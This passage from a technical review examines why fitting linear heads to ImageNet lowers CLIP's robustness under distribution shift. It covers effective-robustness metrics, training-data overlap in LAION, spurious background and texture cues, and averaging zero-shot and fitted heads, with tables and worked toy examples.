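Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that an apparent advantage can arise when models are matched by accuracy on data that resembles only one model's training set. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The CLIP models generally looked more robust at equal ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust at equal accuracy on held-out YFCC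 images.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both accuracies at once. If x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on held-out images from the other training set, their baseline is

logit(β(x, y)) = a · logit(x) + c · logit(y) + b,

and effective robustness is the actual shifted accuracy minus β(x, y). The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. To fit it, they trained models on ImageNet, on the web dataset and on mixtures of the two in different proportions. Neither web dataset came with class labels, so they matched captions to class names to make the held-out test sets, much as Fang and colleagues did for training.

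The table gives mean effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. LAION is a public collection of image–text pairs from the web.

| Models | ImageNet accuracy only | Both accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, in the comparison with YFCC | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| CLIP models trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet models, in the comparison with LAION | −5.05 | −0.02 |
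| CLIP models trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Downloaded OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The ImageNet models start below zero because Shi and colleagues fitted their single-accuracy baseline to all the groups, whereas Taori and colleagues fitted theirs only to ImageNet models. The gap between groups is therefore more informative than either group's value. It shrinks from 11.0 points to almost zero for LAION, and from 4.2 points to 0.7 for YFCC.

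Some of this shrinkage comes from the method. The fit that determined the plane included the CLIP models, and a regression with a second variable that separates the groups tends to absorb the difference between them. The OpenCLIP models are a better test because they were not used in the fit. Their advantage also nearly vanishes on average, but it is still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, and small negative values on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet bring the average down.

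The metric can be tested on two heads that share one frozen encoder. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues with ViT-B/16, the single-prompt zero-shot head scores 66.7% on ImageNet and 57.2% under shift, while the 16-shot probe scores 65.9% and 46.3%. If both heads lie on the same plane, the probe must also be much worse on held-out web images. For example, with invented values of 0.5 for both a and c and 60% for the zero-shot head's accuracy on those images, the probe would have to score about 39%. If the probe scored well above the value the plane predicts, the plane would not explain its drop in accuracy under shift.

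The probe still loses 11 points of raw accuracy whatever the metric, but the metric can change how we interpret that loss. The zero-shot head's class vectors may simply suit the broad range of images on the web, some of which resemble the shifted sets, without giving it any special ability to handle unfamiliar images. Fitting a head to ImageNet would then make it more accurate there but less suited to that broader range. This is close to the fitting explanation and gives language no separate role.

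Shi and colleagues note that their metric requires knowing each model's training data. It therefore can't be applied directly to OpenAI's CLIP models, whose training data are private, or to most of the heads compared so far, since they use those models. They are also unsure how to define the training distribution of a model whose weights average those of two others.

### Sketches in the training data

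A dataset of hundreds of millions of web images may contain the shifted test images or many that look like them. According to Shi and colleagues, Radford and colleagues thought direct overlap was unlikely for CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M, which can be inspected, for training images whose CLIP vectors are nearly identical to those of test images.

They found near duplicates in LAION for 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%), compared with 18 in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet-R, they found 297 and 104 out of 30,000, and for ObjectNet they found none in either. These duplicates can have only a small direct effect on accuracy. A LAION-trained CLIP model classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, against about 49% of all sketches, so the duplicates raise its overall score by roughly 0.6 points.

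Similar images that are not duplicates could matter more. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the closest ImageNet training image to each test image, and then removed every web image that was closer still. The pruned web data was thus no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. They retrained CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder each time, always including ImageNet's training images:

| Web images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
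|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Removing training images similar to the test images lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. CLIP still scored about 30 points higher than an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, which would score only about 14% on sketches. This gap is its effective robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close resemblance between training and test images is one cause of CLIP's performance but not the main one.

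Their pruning left many sketches in place, since a sketch of a cat could remain if it wasn't especially close to any test image. A year later, some of the same researchers trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions such as sketches and paintings (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). By a strict count, at least 6.4% of the most heavily pruned dataset, or about 12 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set, or about 5,000 images.

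They then assembled 57 million web images that their classifier marked as natural and trained CLIP only on those. This model did much worse on renditions, and they attribute the original CLIP's success to training on images in the same style. The two papers are compatible. CLIP doesn't need close copies of the test sketches in its training data, but it does seem to need many other sketches.

This finding also makes the two-accuracy metric harder to interpret. A held-out LAION test set probably contains renditions too, so models matched on LAION accuracy are also partly matched on how well they classify sketches and paintings. This matching would remove some of the advantage on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which measure the same ability.

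CLIP's training on sketches could also affect two heads on the same frozen encoder differently, even though both receive the same image vectors. CLIP's text encoder was trained alongside images in many styles, while a linear probe fits its class vectors almost entirely to photographs. Part of the zero-shot head's advantage on ImageNet-R may therefore come from familiarity with renditions, which the probe loses. This explanation doesn't extend to ObjectNet, whose images are photographs with no near duplicates in LAION-400M. CLIP's full-data fitted heads still lose two to four points there.

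## Why does fitting a head to ImageNet labels lower robustness?

In 2021, Radford and colleagues asked how fitting a head could add 9.2 points on ImageNet without improving average accuracy under shift. They asked whether the gain came from "exploiting spurious correlations", whether it was specific to CLIP, and whether training the whole network would have the same effect. They wrote that they did "not have confident answers to these questions at this time."

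Later work has shown that fitting a head to ImageNet also lowers the effective robustness of encoders trained on JFT without any text, so the effect isn't limited to CLIP. Training the whole network lowers it too. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models further on ImageNet. The models lost effective robustness, but with almost all of the pre-training datasets they kept a significant part of it.

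It is only partly known whether spurious correlations (patterns that accompany a class in one set of images but not in others) explain the loss of robustness. A fitted head may rely on such patterns, or it may learn ImageNet's labelling conventions. ImageNet may also provide little information about some feature directions that matter in other images, and with few labels the weights may be poor estimates.

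These explanations need to account for two different patterns. A head trained on the full training set is much more accurate than the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet but almost no better under shift. When the head is trained on only 16 examples per class, it matches the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet and is about 11 points worse under shift.

### An illustration with three features

The numbers in this example are invented. The two classes are y = +1 and y = −1, and every image has three independent features with variance 1. Feature 1 is what the class name describes, feature 2 is context such as the background, and feature 3 is a real property of the object that the text does not describe. On ImageNet, the feature means are (1, 1, 1) for y = +1 and (−1, −1, −1) for y = −1. Under shift, the mean of feature 2 becomes −0.5 for y = +1 and +0.5 for y = −1, so the context points weakly to the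 wrong class.

A head with weights w predicts the class from the sign of w · x. For an image from a class with mean μ, this score has a normal distribution with mean w · μ and variance ‖w‖². For the first class, the probability of a correct answer is therefore

accuracy = Φ(w · μ / ‖w‖),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. By symmetry, the other class gives the same value.

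On ImageNet, the log odds of the first class are 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). Logistic regression with unlimited data therefore gives all three features equal weight. The scale of the weights has no effect on accuracy, so we can write the fitted head as (1, 1, 1).

| Head | Weights | ImageNet | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (1, 0, 0) | Φ(1) = 84.1% | Φ(1) = 84.1% |
| Fitted | (1, 1, 1) | Φ(3/√3) = Φ(1.732) = 95.8% | Φ(1.5/√3) = Φ(0.866) = 80.7% |
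| Average of the two | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | Φ(2/√1.5) = Φ(1.633) = 94.9% | Φ(1.25/√1.5) = Φ(1.021) = 84.6% |

The fitted head scores 11.7 points higher than the text head on ImageNet but 3.4 points lower under shift. No other head does better on ImageNet, so the loss under shift isn't due to a fitting error. Averaging the two heads keeps most of the ImageNet gain and does slightly better than the text head under shift, because halving the weight on context reduces the loss while feature 3 still helps.

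In this example, the fitted head scores below the text head only when feature 2's mean drops below about −0.27, so that context is misleading. If the mean were zero, context would be useless but the fitted head would still score Φ(2/√3) = 87.6%, 3.5 points above the text head. That looks like ImageNetV2, where fitting helps but by less than on ImageNet.

Feature 3 may have a counterpart in CLIP. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP treats a scene as an unordered list of words when it matches images to text, but not within the image vectors. The image vector might then record which of two animals is blue even though the text head can't use that information. The paper also describes a problem with testing this using a linear classifier. In one synthetic dataset, the animal on the left is always blue or grass-covered and the one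 on the right is always red or stone, so a classifier that gets an animal's colour right may have inferred it from the animal's position.

### Cues that predict the class only in ImageNet

If fitted heads rely on ImageNet's backgrounds and similar cues, they should do worse on ImageNet images that lack those cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to check this. The researchers asked people to judge whether the patterns a network uses for each class are part of the object. They found 630 spurious class–feature pairs in 357 ImageNet classes, such as water for otters. They then ranked each class's images by how strongly the spurious cues appear, and compared accuracy on the ten highest- and ten lowest-ranked validation images.

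All 89 models tested were less accurate without the cues, typically by 10 to 30 points. Zero-shot CLIP did better on the images without cues than expected from the trend across models. But the models differ in their encoders as well as their heads, so this advantage may not come from the head.

A more direct test would use these images to compare the zero-shot head with a linear head fitted to ImageNet, both on the same frozen CLIP encoder. If the fitted head lost more accuracy than the zero-shot head when the cues were missing, neither the encoder nor a change of source or style could explain the difference, since both heads share the encoder and all the images come from ImageNet.

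A second prediction is that fitting the head to different images, in which the cue no longer correlates with the class, should restore the lost robustness. In the three-feature example, feature 2 would be uninformative in such data, and logistic regression would give the weights (1, 0, 1). That head's accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% on both ImageNet and shifted images, which is 3.7 points below the ImageNet-fitted head on ImageNet and 11.4 points above it under shift.

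In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. They then discarded the network's head and fitted a new one by logistic regression to a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird type and background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while mean accuracy, weighted by how common each combination is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

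They also trained a network on images in which bird and background always matched. It scored 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but the background was overriding that information.

The same repair also works on ImageNet. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues tuned only the heads of five trained models, using the 100 images with the weakest spurious cues from each of the 357 classes. The accuracy gap between images with and without the cues shrank by 10 to 20 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Tuning on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, so the improvement depended on which images were used.

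However, Kirichenko and colleagues did not test any CLIP encoders. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried re-fitting on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve performance on the worst groups but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious cues.

### Is the background the main cue?

Fitting a head to CLIP hurts performance most on ImageNet-R, whose images differ from ImageNet's mainly in style, so reliance on background isn't an obvious explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether background explains the drop by fitting heads to images from nine broad ImageNet classes with randomly swapped backgrounds. These heads did much better on unfamiliar backgrounds but only slightly better on ImageNet-R.

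Texture seems to matter more there. The same authors fitted a head to ordinary ImageNet images together with a stylised version of ImageNet, in which a style-transfer method has removed the original textures. They used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the frozen encoder:

| Images used to fit the head | Predictions by shape when shape and texture conflict | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
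| ImageNet (original head) | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% |
| Stylised ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% |
| Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% |

With both sets of images, the head gains 3.4 points on ImageNet-R and loses 1.5 on ImageNet. So an ImageNet head can rely on texture more than the encoder requires, and this lowers its accuracy on renditions. The same treatment gave no gain on ImageNet-R for a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset.

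A CLIP probe may well rely on texture in the same way. This could be tested by fitting one head to ordinary images and another to stylised images, both on a frozen CLIP encoder, and comparing them with the zero-shot head.

### Zero-shot heads use misleading cues too

Zero-shot heads often handle unusual backgrounds poorly, which suggests that misleading cues affect them as well as fitted heads. Radford and colleagues warned in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations found in both its pre-training data and the test images.

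*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set built around this possibility. It contains about 13,000 photographs of animals from 45 ImageNet classes, divided by background into an easy and a hard group. One zero-shot CLIP model recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

| Model | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
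|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, one prompt | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's prompts | 76.58 | 60.58 | 16.00 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, one prompt | 86.36 | 73.14 | 13.21 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, OpenAI's prompts | 86.45 | 76.30 | 10.15 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
| ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet | 83.74 | 72.69 | 11.05 |

With a single prompt, the large CLIP model is more accurate than the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 on easy backgrounds and less accurate on hard ones, which reverses the usual finding on shifted test sets. Changing the prompts reduces the CLIP model's drop in accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds by about three points. The encoder stays the same when the prompts change, so some of the reliance on background must come from the text head. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, better prompts barely reduce the drop.

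The way the images were selected exaggerates CLIP's weakness. Wang, Lin and colleagues kept only the classes for which one CLIP model's accuracy changed by more than five points between backgrounds, much as the makers of ImageNet-A kept images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Other CLIP models trained on other data also show large drops, so the result is not specific to that model. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on background cannot explain all of the gap. Photographs of polar bears on grass may differ from those on snow in other ways, such as the animal's pose or distance from the camera.

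Zero-shot CLIP also uses backgrounds in other tests. On Waterbirds, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 88.3% accuracy for waterbirds on water and 70.1% for waterbirds on land. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP correctly classifies only about 42% of spiders photographed against a beach when the options are spider and crab.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. In their model, each image and its caption share a real feature and a spurious one, and the spurious feature almost always agrees with the class. If the spurious feature is strong enough, a simplified linear version of CLIP misclassifies at least about half of the images where that feature disagrees with the class. They tested this by training CLIP further on images of objects with coloured backgrounds, where 80% of each class's images had one particular background colour.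 CLIP's training objective gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the background colour.

We can add this to the three-feature example by giving the text head some weight on context, say (1, 0.5, 0). It scores Φ(1.5/√1.25) = 91.0% on ImageNet and Φ(0.75/√1.25) = 74.9% under shift, where the fitted head scores 80.7%. Fitting to ImageNet would improve robustness here, because the fitted head also uses feature 3.

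So both fitted heads and text heads can use shortcuts, and each picks up the misleading cues in whatever data determined its weights. Many of ImageNet's cues fail on the usual shifted test sets, whereas CounterAnimal's images were chosen so that cues learned from the web fail. ImageNet-trained models differ from CLIP in their encoders as well as their heads, so we can't tell from the table whether fitting a probe to CLIP would help on CounterAnimal.

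*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a harsher use of the same photographs, in which classifiers are fitted to pairs of similar animals. One species always appears on snow, for example, and the other always on grass. If a probe fails when the backgrounds change, it must have learned the background during fitting. Running the zero-shot head on the same pairs would separate cues learned in fitting from those learned in pre-training.

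### ImageNet's labels and class boundaries

Some of what a head learns from ImageNet may be about how annotators label images more than what the objects look like. For example, many photographs show a car and its wheels, and ImageNet has classes for both. Annotators choose between them partly by convention, and a head can learn that convention from labelled images but not from the class names.

This explanation predicts gains on ImageNet and on test sets with similar labelling, and little change elsewhere. The gain on ImageNetV2 fits this prediction, but ImageNetV2 also shares ImageNet's backgrounds and other cues, so the gain doesn't favour either explanation over the other.

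About 14% of ImageNet validation images contain objects from several classes, according to a later relabelling of the set. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports that, for "car wheel", models are on average 54.2 points *less* accurate on images where the spurious cue, the body of the car, is prominent. In the five classes where accuracy falls most when the cue is prominent, 80% of the images with the strongest cues contain several objects, compared with 8% of those with the weakest.

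These images can't easily account for the whole ImageNet gain. In the later replication, the fitted head on the large CLIP encoder gains 8.6 points. If the whole gain came from these images, which make up 14% of the total, accuracy on them would have to rise by 61 points, so the zero-shot head could have scored at most 39% on them. Conventions for separating closely related classes, such as similar dog breeds, could also contribute to the gain. It would help to measure the gain separately on images with one object and images with several.

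Resolving ambiguous class names, by contrast, should improve accuracy on shifted test sets as well as on ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) found over 220 cases in which CLIP's internal features respond to the wrong thing for an ImageNet class, including "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and text printed in the image. CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but was significantly worse with ambiguous names and text in images. A probe that learns from photographs which kind of crane the ImageNet label refers to should also do better on sketches of cranes.

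Labelling conventions could therefore explain why the full-data heads' gain on ImageNet doesn't carry over to other datasets. They don't explain why accuracy falls on ImageNet-R, unless the conventions conflict with that dataset's labels. They also don't explain why the 16-shot heads lose accuracy, since those heads don't improve on ImageNet in the first place.

### Directions that ImageNet barely constrains

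Some features, possibly including line thickness, may hardly vary among ImageNet's photographs but vary a lot among sketches or paintings. The training images then provide little information about the right weight for such a feature, so the starting weights or the penalty determine it.

Suppose the fitted head in the example has a fourth feature with weight 1. The feature is zero for every photograph, so it doesn't affect ImageNet accuracy. Suppose also that in shifted images it varies independently of the class, with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the score then rises from 3 to 7, and shifted accuracy falls from 80.7% to Φ(1.5/√7) = 71.5%. A penalty on large weights would remove this weight, but if the text head had a helpful weight on the same feature, the penalty would remove that too.

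With about 1,280 images per class and 512 dimensions, the training data probably constrain most directions of the head's weights reasonably well. If poorly constrained directions were the main problem, full-data heads with different starting weights and penalties should agree on ImageNet and disagree elsewhere. But linear heads fitted to the full training set converge to similar solutions, and two implementations with different optimisers found losses of about the same size.

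Sixteen images of a class, however, can differ from their mean in at most 15 independent directions, so they give no information about how the class varies in the other 497. Images of other classes help only if all classes vary in similar ways. This explanation therefore fits the loss of robustness in few-shot training much better than the loss in full-data training.

Recent work on the geometry of CLIP is relevant but doesn't settle the question. Uselis and colleagues study when a linear head fitted to some combinations of concepts will work on the rest. They prove that, for concepts with two values each, if heads fitted to different valid subsets must make the same predictions, then each image vector must be a sum of one part per concept, with the parts at right angles. CLIP's image vectors only partly have this structure, and models with more of it do better on unseen combinations. Where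 the structure is imperfect, a head's behaviour can depend on which combinations it was fitted to. Even perfect structure doesn't protect a head when ImageNet ties a background to a class. The three-feature example shows this, because its features are already at right angles.

Crabbé and colleagues analyse heads with a singular value decomposition, which splits the weight matrix W into separate directions of the image vector and gives each a strength. They rate a direction as important if it has a large share of the total strength and the vectors of ImageNet images point strongly along it. Robust zero-shot CLIP models all have one direction that is far more important than the average. Training the whole network on ImageNet keeps that direction but makes it stand out less.

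That training also changes the encoder, so the head may not be the cause of the weakening. Some non-robust models also have such directions, so they are an unreliable sign of robustness. In a text head, the dominant direction may also consist largely of a component that all 1,000 class vectors share, which doesn't affect the predictions. Subtracting the mean class vector before the decomposition would remove this shared component.

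Crabbé and colleagues found that only robust models have "outlier features", a few numbers in the image vector that are far larger than the rest. These features belong to the encoder, and fitting a head to a frozen encoder doesn't change them, so they can't explain a loss that comes from the head.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) looks more directly at which directions carry misleading cues. It decomposes the weights of the last four layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14 into 4,096 directions and uses a language model to rate how strongly each one relates to background or location. Removing the highly rated directions makes the classifier more robust on Waterbirds. This method edits the encoder, but the same ratings could help check whether a fitted head gives background more weight than a text head does.

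Measuring the angle between each probe vector and its text embedding would be simpler but wouldn't answer that question, because robustness depends on the direction in which the probe has moved, not just how far. In the three-feature example, the heads (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are both 45 degrees from the text head and both score 92.1% on ImageNet. Under shift, the first still scores 92.1%, but the second, which uses context instead of the real cue, scores Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8%.

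### Noise in few-shot heads

A 16-shot probe estimates each class vector from very little data. If noise in these estimates causes the drop in accuracy, training on more images should reduce it. The full-data head recovers most of the raw accuracy lost at 16 shots, as this explanation predicts. More constrained heads should also lose less accuracy. CoOp, fitted to the same number of images per class, loses no mean accuracy under shift, although keeping the class names probably helps too.

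Noise alone doesn't explain why the probe matches the zero-shot head on ImageNet and falls so far behind elsewhere. To see why, add 189 features to the example that carry no information about the class, for a total of 192. Estimate the head by averaging 16 images from each class, after reversing the signs for the second class. Each weight then has an error with variance 1/32, and the squared errors add up to about 192/32 = 6. The head's squared length rises from 3 to about 9, which gives:

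- ImageNet: Φ(3/3) = 84.1%, the same as the text head
- shifted images: Φ(1.5/3) = 69.1%, 15 points below the text head

The noise cancels the ImageNet gain from fitting, but the head still depends on context. A noisy head that ignored context would be equally accurate on both kinds of image, so noise alone can't produce the few-shot pattern.

Misleading context or poorly constrained directions in the trained head could lower robustness. Suppose context stays reliable, but the 189 uninformative features have twice the standard deviation in shifted images. The score's variance then rises from 9 to about 26.7, and accuracy falls to Φ(3/√26.7) = 71.9%, which is 12 points below the text head.

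This mechanism explains little of the robustness loss at full data. Going from 16 to 1,280 images per class divides the squared errors by 80, from 6 to 0.075, and ImageNet accuracy in the example rises to 95.6%, almost the limit. The full-data loss must therefore come mostly from what the head learns from ImageNet. Misleading cues are the best-supported explanation, though most of the evidence comes from encoders other than CLIP's. Labelling conventions may also add to the ImageNet gain.

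The 16-shot loss could come from misleading cues in ImageNet or from directions that 16 images per class constrain poorly. One can test these explanations with a frozen CLIP encoder by fitting two probes to different random sets of 16 images per class and subtracting one from the other. The subtraction largely cancels what both probes learned from ImageNet, including its misleading cues, and leaves mostly noise. If image vectors from ImageNet-R vary much more along these differences than ImageNet's do, poorly constrained directions cause at least part of the loss.

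## Can a head be trained on ImageNet without losing robustness?

A trained head can be more accurate than the zero-shot head on both ImageNet and shifted images. With CLIP's ViT-L/14@336px, a head halfway between the zero-shot weights and fully fitted weights scores 83.7% on ImageNet (7.1 points above the zero-shot head) and 75.9% on the five shifted sets (2.5 points above). Its effective robustness is still lower than the zero-shot head's.

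### Averaging the two heads

Let W₀ be the zero-shot head, W₁ the head fitted to ImageNet, and α the share given to the fitted head. For any image vector g(x),

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁.

The left side gives the scores of a single head with averaged weights, and the right side gives the average of the two heads' scores. They are equal because the scores are linear in W and both heads receive the same image vector. We can therefore store a single matrix, classify images without extra computation, and try any α without retraining.

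Wortsman and colleagues evaluated 21 values of α with heads fitted to the full ImageNet training set. The table shows five of those values, with effective robustness calculated from the illustrative trend.

| α | ViT-L/14@336px, ImageNet | ViT-L/14@336px, five shifts | Effective robustness | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 23.8 | 68.4 | 58.4 |
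| 0.25 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 74.7 | 60.7 |
| 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 | 15.2 | 78.2 | 61.0 |
| 0.8 | 85.3 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| 1 (fitted) | 85.2 | 72.6 | 9.2 | 79.9 | 57.2 |

With the large encoder and equal weights, the averaged head is more accurate than both the zero-shot head and the fitted head on every shifted set, including ImageNet-R (89.6%, against 89.0% and 85.3%). Its ImageNet accuracy is 1.5 points lower than the fitted head's. With ViT-B/16, it is more accurate than both on four shifted sets, but 0.4 points less accurate than the zero-shot head on ImageNet-R.

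Choosing one of the two heads at random for each image would give accuracies halfway between theirs, or 80.9% on ImageNet and 73.0% under shift for the large encoder. The averaged head does almost three points better on both.

Effective robustness falls steadily as α rises. The invented trend doesn't cause this, because the fall also appears on ImageNetV2 with the trend that Andreassen and colleagues published, where effective robustness is 5.8 points for the zero-shot head, 2.8 for the equal average and 0.3 for the fitted head. Averaging therefore limits the robustness lost by fitting but doesn't prevent the loss. This would be an odd reason to prefer the zero-shot head, though, since with the large encoder it is less accurate than the average on all six test sets.

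The zero-shot weights don't have to come from text. For the JFT-trained ViT-H/14, whose zero-shot head reuses the weights of matching JFT categories, the equal average scores 81.5% on ImageNet and 69.8% under shift. The fitted head scores 84.0% and 67.5%. (The 2.2-point gain at α = 0.8 for this model came from fine-tuning the whole network. When only the head is fitted, the gain at α = 0.8 is 1.8 points, for a loss of 0.4 on ImageNet.)

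### What the frozen features already contain

The averaged head is a weight matrix on the same image vectors, so logistic regression could have produced it. The fit gave a different head because its objective depends only on performance on ImageNet. The encoder's features are good enough for a linear head to reach 75.9% under shift.

The head at α = 0.8 matches the fitted head's ImageNet accuracy to within 0.1 points and is 2.2 points more accurate under shift. Two heads with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can therefore differ noticeably on other images.

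Some of what the fitted head learns must also be useful outside ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, the fitted head scores 58.7%, below the zero-shot head's 60.9%, yet averaging the two heads gives 63.0%. If the fitted head had learned only ImageNet's peculiarities, averaging it in should not have helped on sketches. The averaged head in the three-feature example behaves the same way.

All the heads in the table lie on one straight line through a space of 768,000 weights, so the best of them gives only a lower bound on what a linear head can achieve with these features. Training a head on labelled sketches, paintings and ObjectNet photographs, and testing it on held-out ones, would show roughly how much better a linear head could do.

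Fine-tuning the encoder seems to add little once the weights are averaged. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network and averaged its weights equally with the original ones. The averaged network scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% under shift, where it was only one point above the averaged head. Without averaging, the fine-tuned network scored 68.6% under shift, well below the fitted linear head.

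### Why the average beats both heads

Averaging can't correct an error that both heads make confidently. Wortsman and colleagues therefore measured the share of images that exactly one head classifies correctly. As a baseline, they used two linear heads fitted to different halves of ImageNet, because heads fitted to the same images barely differ. The share was higher for the zero-shot and fitted heads than for the baseline pair, both on ImageNet and under shift.

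The accuracies alone imply a minimum amount of disagreement. If the heads have accuracies a and b, and exactly one is right on a share d of the images, then at least one is right on (a + b + d)/2. For the average to reach 75.9% when its parents score 73.4% and 72.6%, d must be at least 5.8%. (This ignores the images on which the average picks a correct class that neither head ranked first.)

When the two heads disagree, averaging their scores helps only if the average tends to favor the head that is right. Suppose the zero-shot head gives a sketch of a terrier a score of 30 for "terrier" and 25 for "spaniel", while the fitted head gives 20 and 22. The averages are 25 and 23.5, so the combined prediction is "terrier", because the zero-shot head's margin of 5 is larger than the fitted head's margin of 2.

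Wortsman and colleagues measured this strength by the margin, the difference between a head's highest and second-highest scores. The zero-shot head has the larger mean margin under shift, and the fitted head has the larger one on ImageNet. When the two heads disagreed, the average's prediction matched the fitted head's more often on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and the zero-shot head's more often on the other four sets. The average therefore tends to agree with whichever head suits the images, although it is given no information about which dataset they came from.

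Doubling all the weights of a head doubles its margins without changing its predictions, so a difference in margins between two heads partly reflects the scale of their scores. But if the ratio of the zero-shot margin to the fitted margin is higher on sketches than on ImageNet, it stays higher however either head is rescaled.

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, avoid the problem of units by adjusting each model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out ImageNet images. They compared zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 with a version whose encoder they had also fine-tuned, so their result is only indirect evidence about heads. The order of the confidences is nevertheless the same:

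| Test set | Zero-shot, confidence | Zero-shot, accuracy | Fine-tuned, confidence | Fine-tuned, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.1 | 68.4 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.2 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.2 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 77.5 | 57.8 | 52.4 |

The fine-tuned model is overconfident by ten points on ImageNet-Sketch, where it is almost as confident as the zero-shot model, which performs better. On ImageNet-R, the zero-shot model is clearly more confident.

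### Score scales and the mixing weight

Because units matter, α = 0.5 doesn't by itself mean that the two heads have equal influence. If the weights of the fitted head were M times as large, averaging at α would give the same predictions as averaging the original heads at

α′ = αM / (1 − α + αM).

With M = 3, a nominal half-and-half mixture is really a mixture at α′ = 0.75, which would lower the large encoder's accuracy under distribution shift from 75.9% to 75.1%. Leaving CLIP's scale of about 100 out of the zero-shot head would be a worse mistake, because the fitted head would then have 99% of the influence and the averaged head would be almost the same as the fitted one.

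Wortsman and colleagues include CLIP's scale in W₀. For ALIGN, they first rescaled the zero-shot weights using ImageNet's training images. A trained head's scale depends on the penalty on large weights and on when training stops, so a mixing weight that works for one training recipe may not work for another.

Choosing α to maximise accuracy on held-out ImageNet images gives the fitted head too much weight. With ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy peaks at 80.0% for α = 0.9, where shifted accuracy is 58.3%, 2.7 points below the equal average and no better than the zero-shot head. With the large encoder, ImageNet accuracy stays at 85.3% from α = 0.8 to 0.95 while shifted accuracy falls from 74.8% to 73.3%, so ImageNet accuracy does not show that the lower end of that range is better.

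Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with their fine-tuned ViT-B/16. Compared with adding the scores, choosing the mixing weight on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.1% to 82.7%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 73.1% to 64.7% and on sketches from 52.1% to 47.9%.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the test images. Averaged over the five shifts, this is within 0.1 points of the best fixed α with either encoder. They had seen results on these sets before recommending it, but a single round number shared by several models can overfit only slightly. This value may suit small training sets less well. In experiments on seven ordinary datasets, smaller values worked better with one labelled image per class, and larger values did as the number of images grew.

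### Calibrated ensembles

Instead of choosing α, one can put the two heads' confidences on the same footing. Kumar and colleagues divide each model's scores by a temperature T, chosen so that on held-out images from the training distribution

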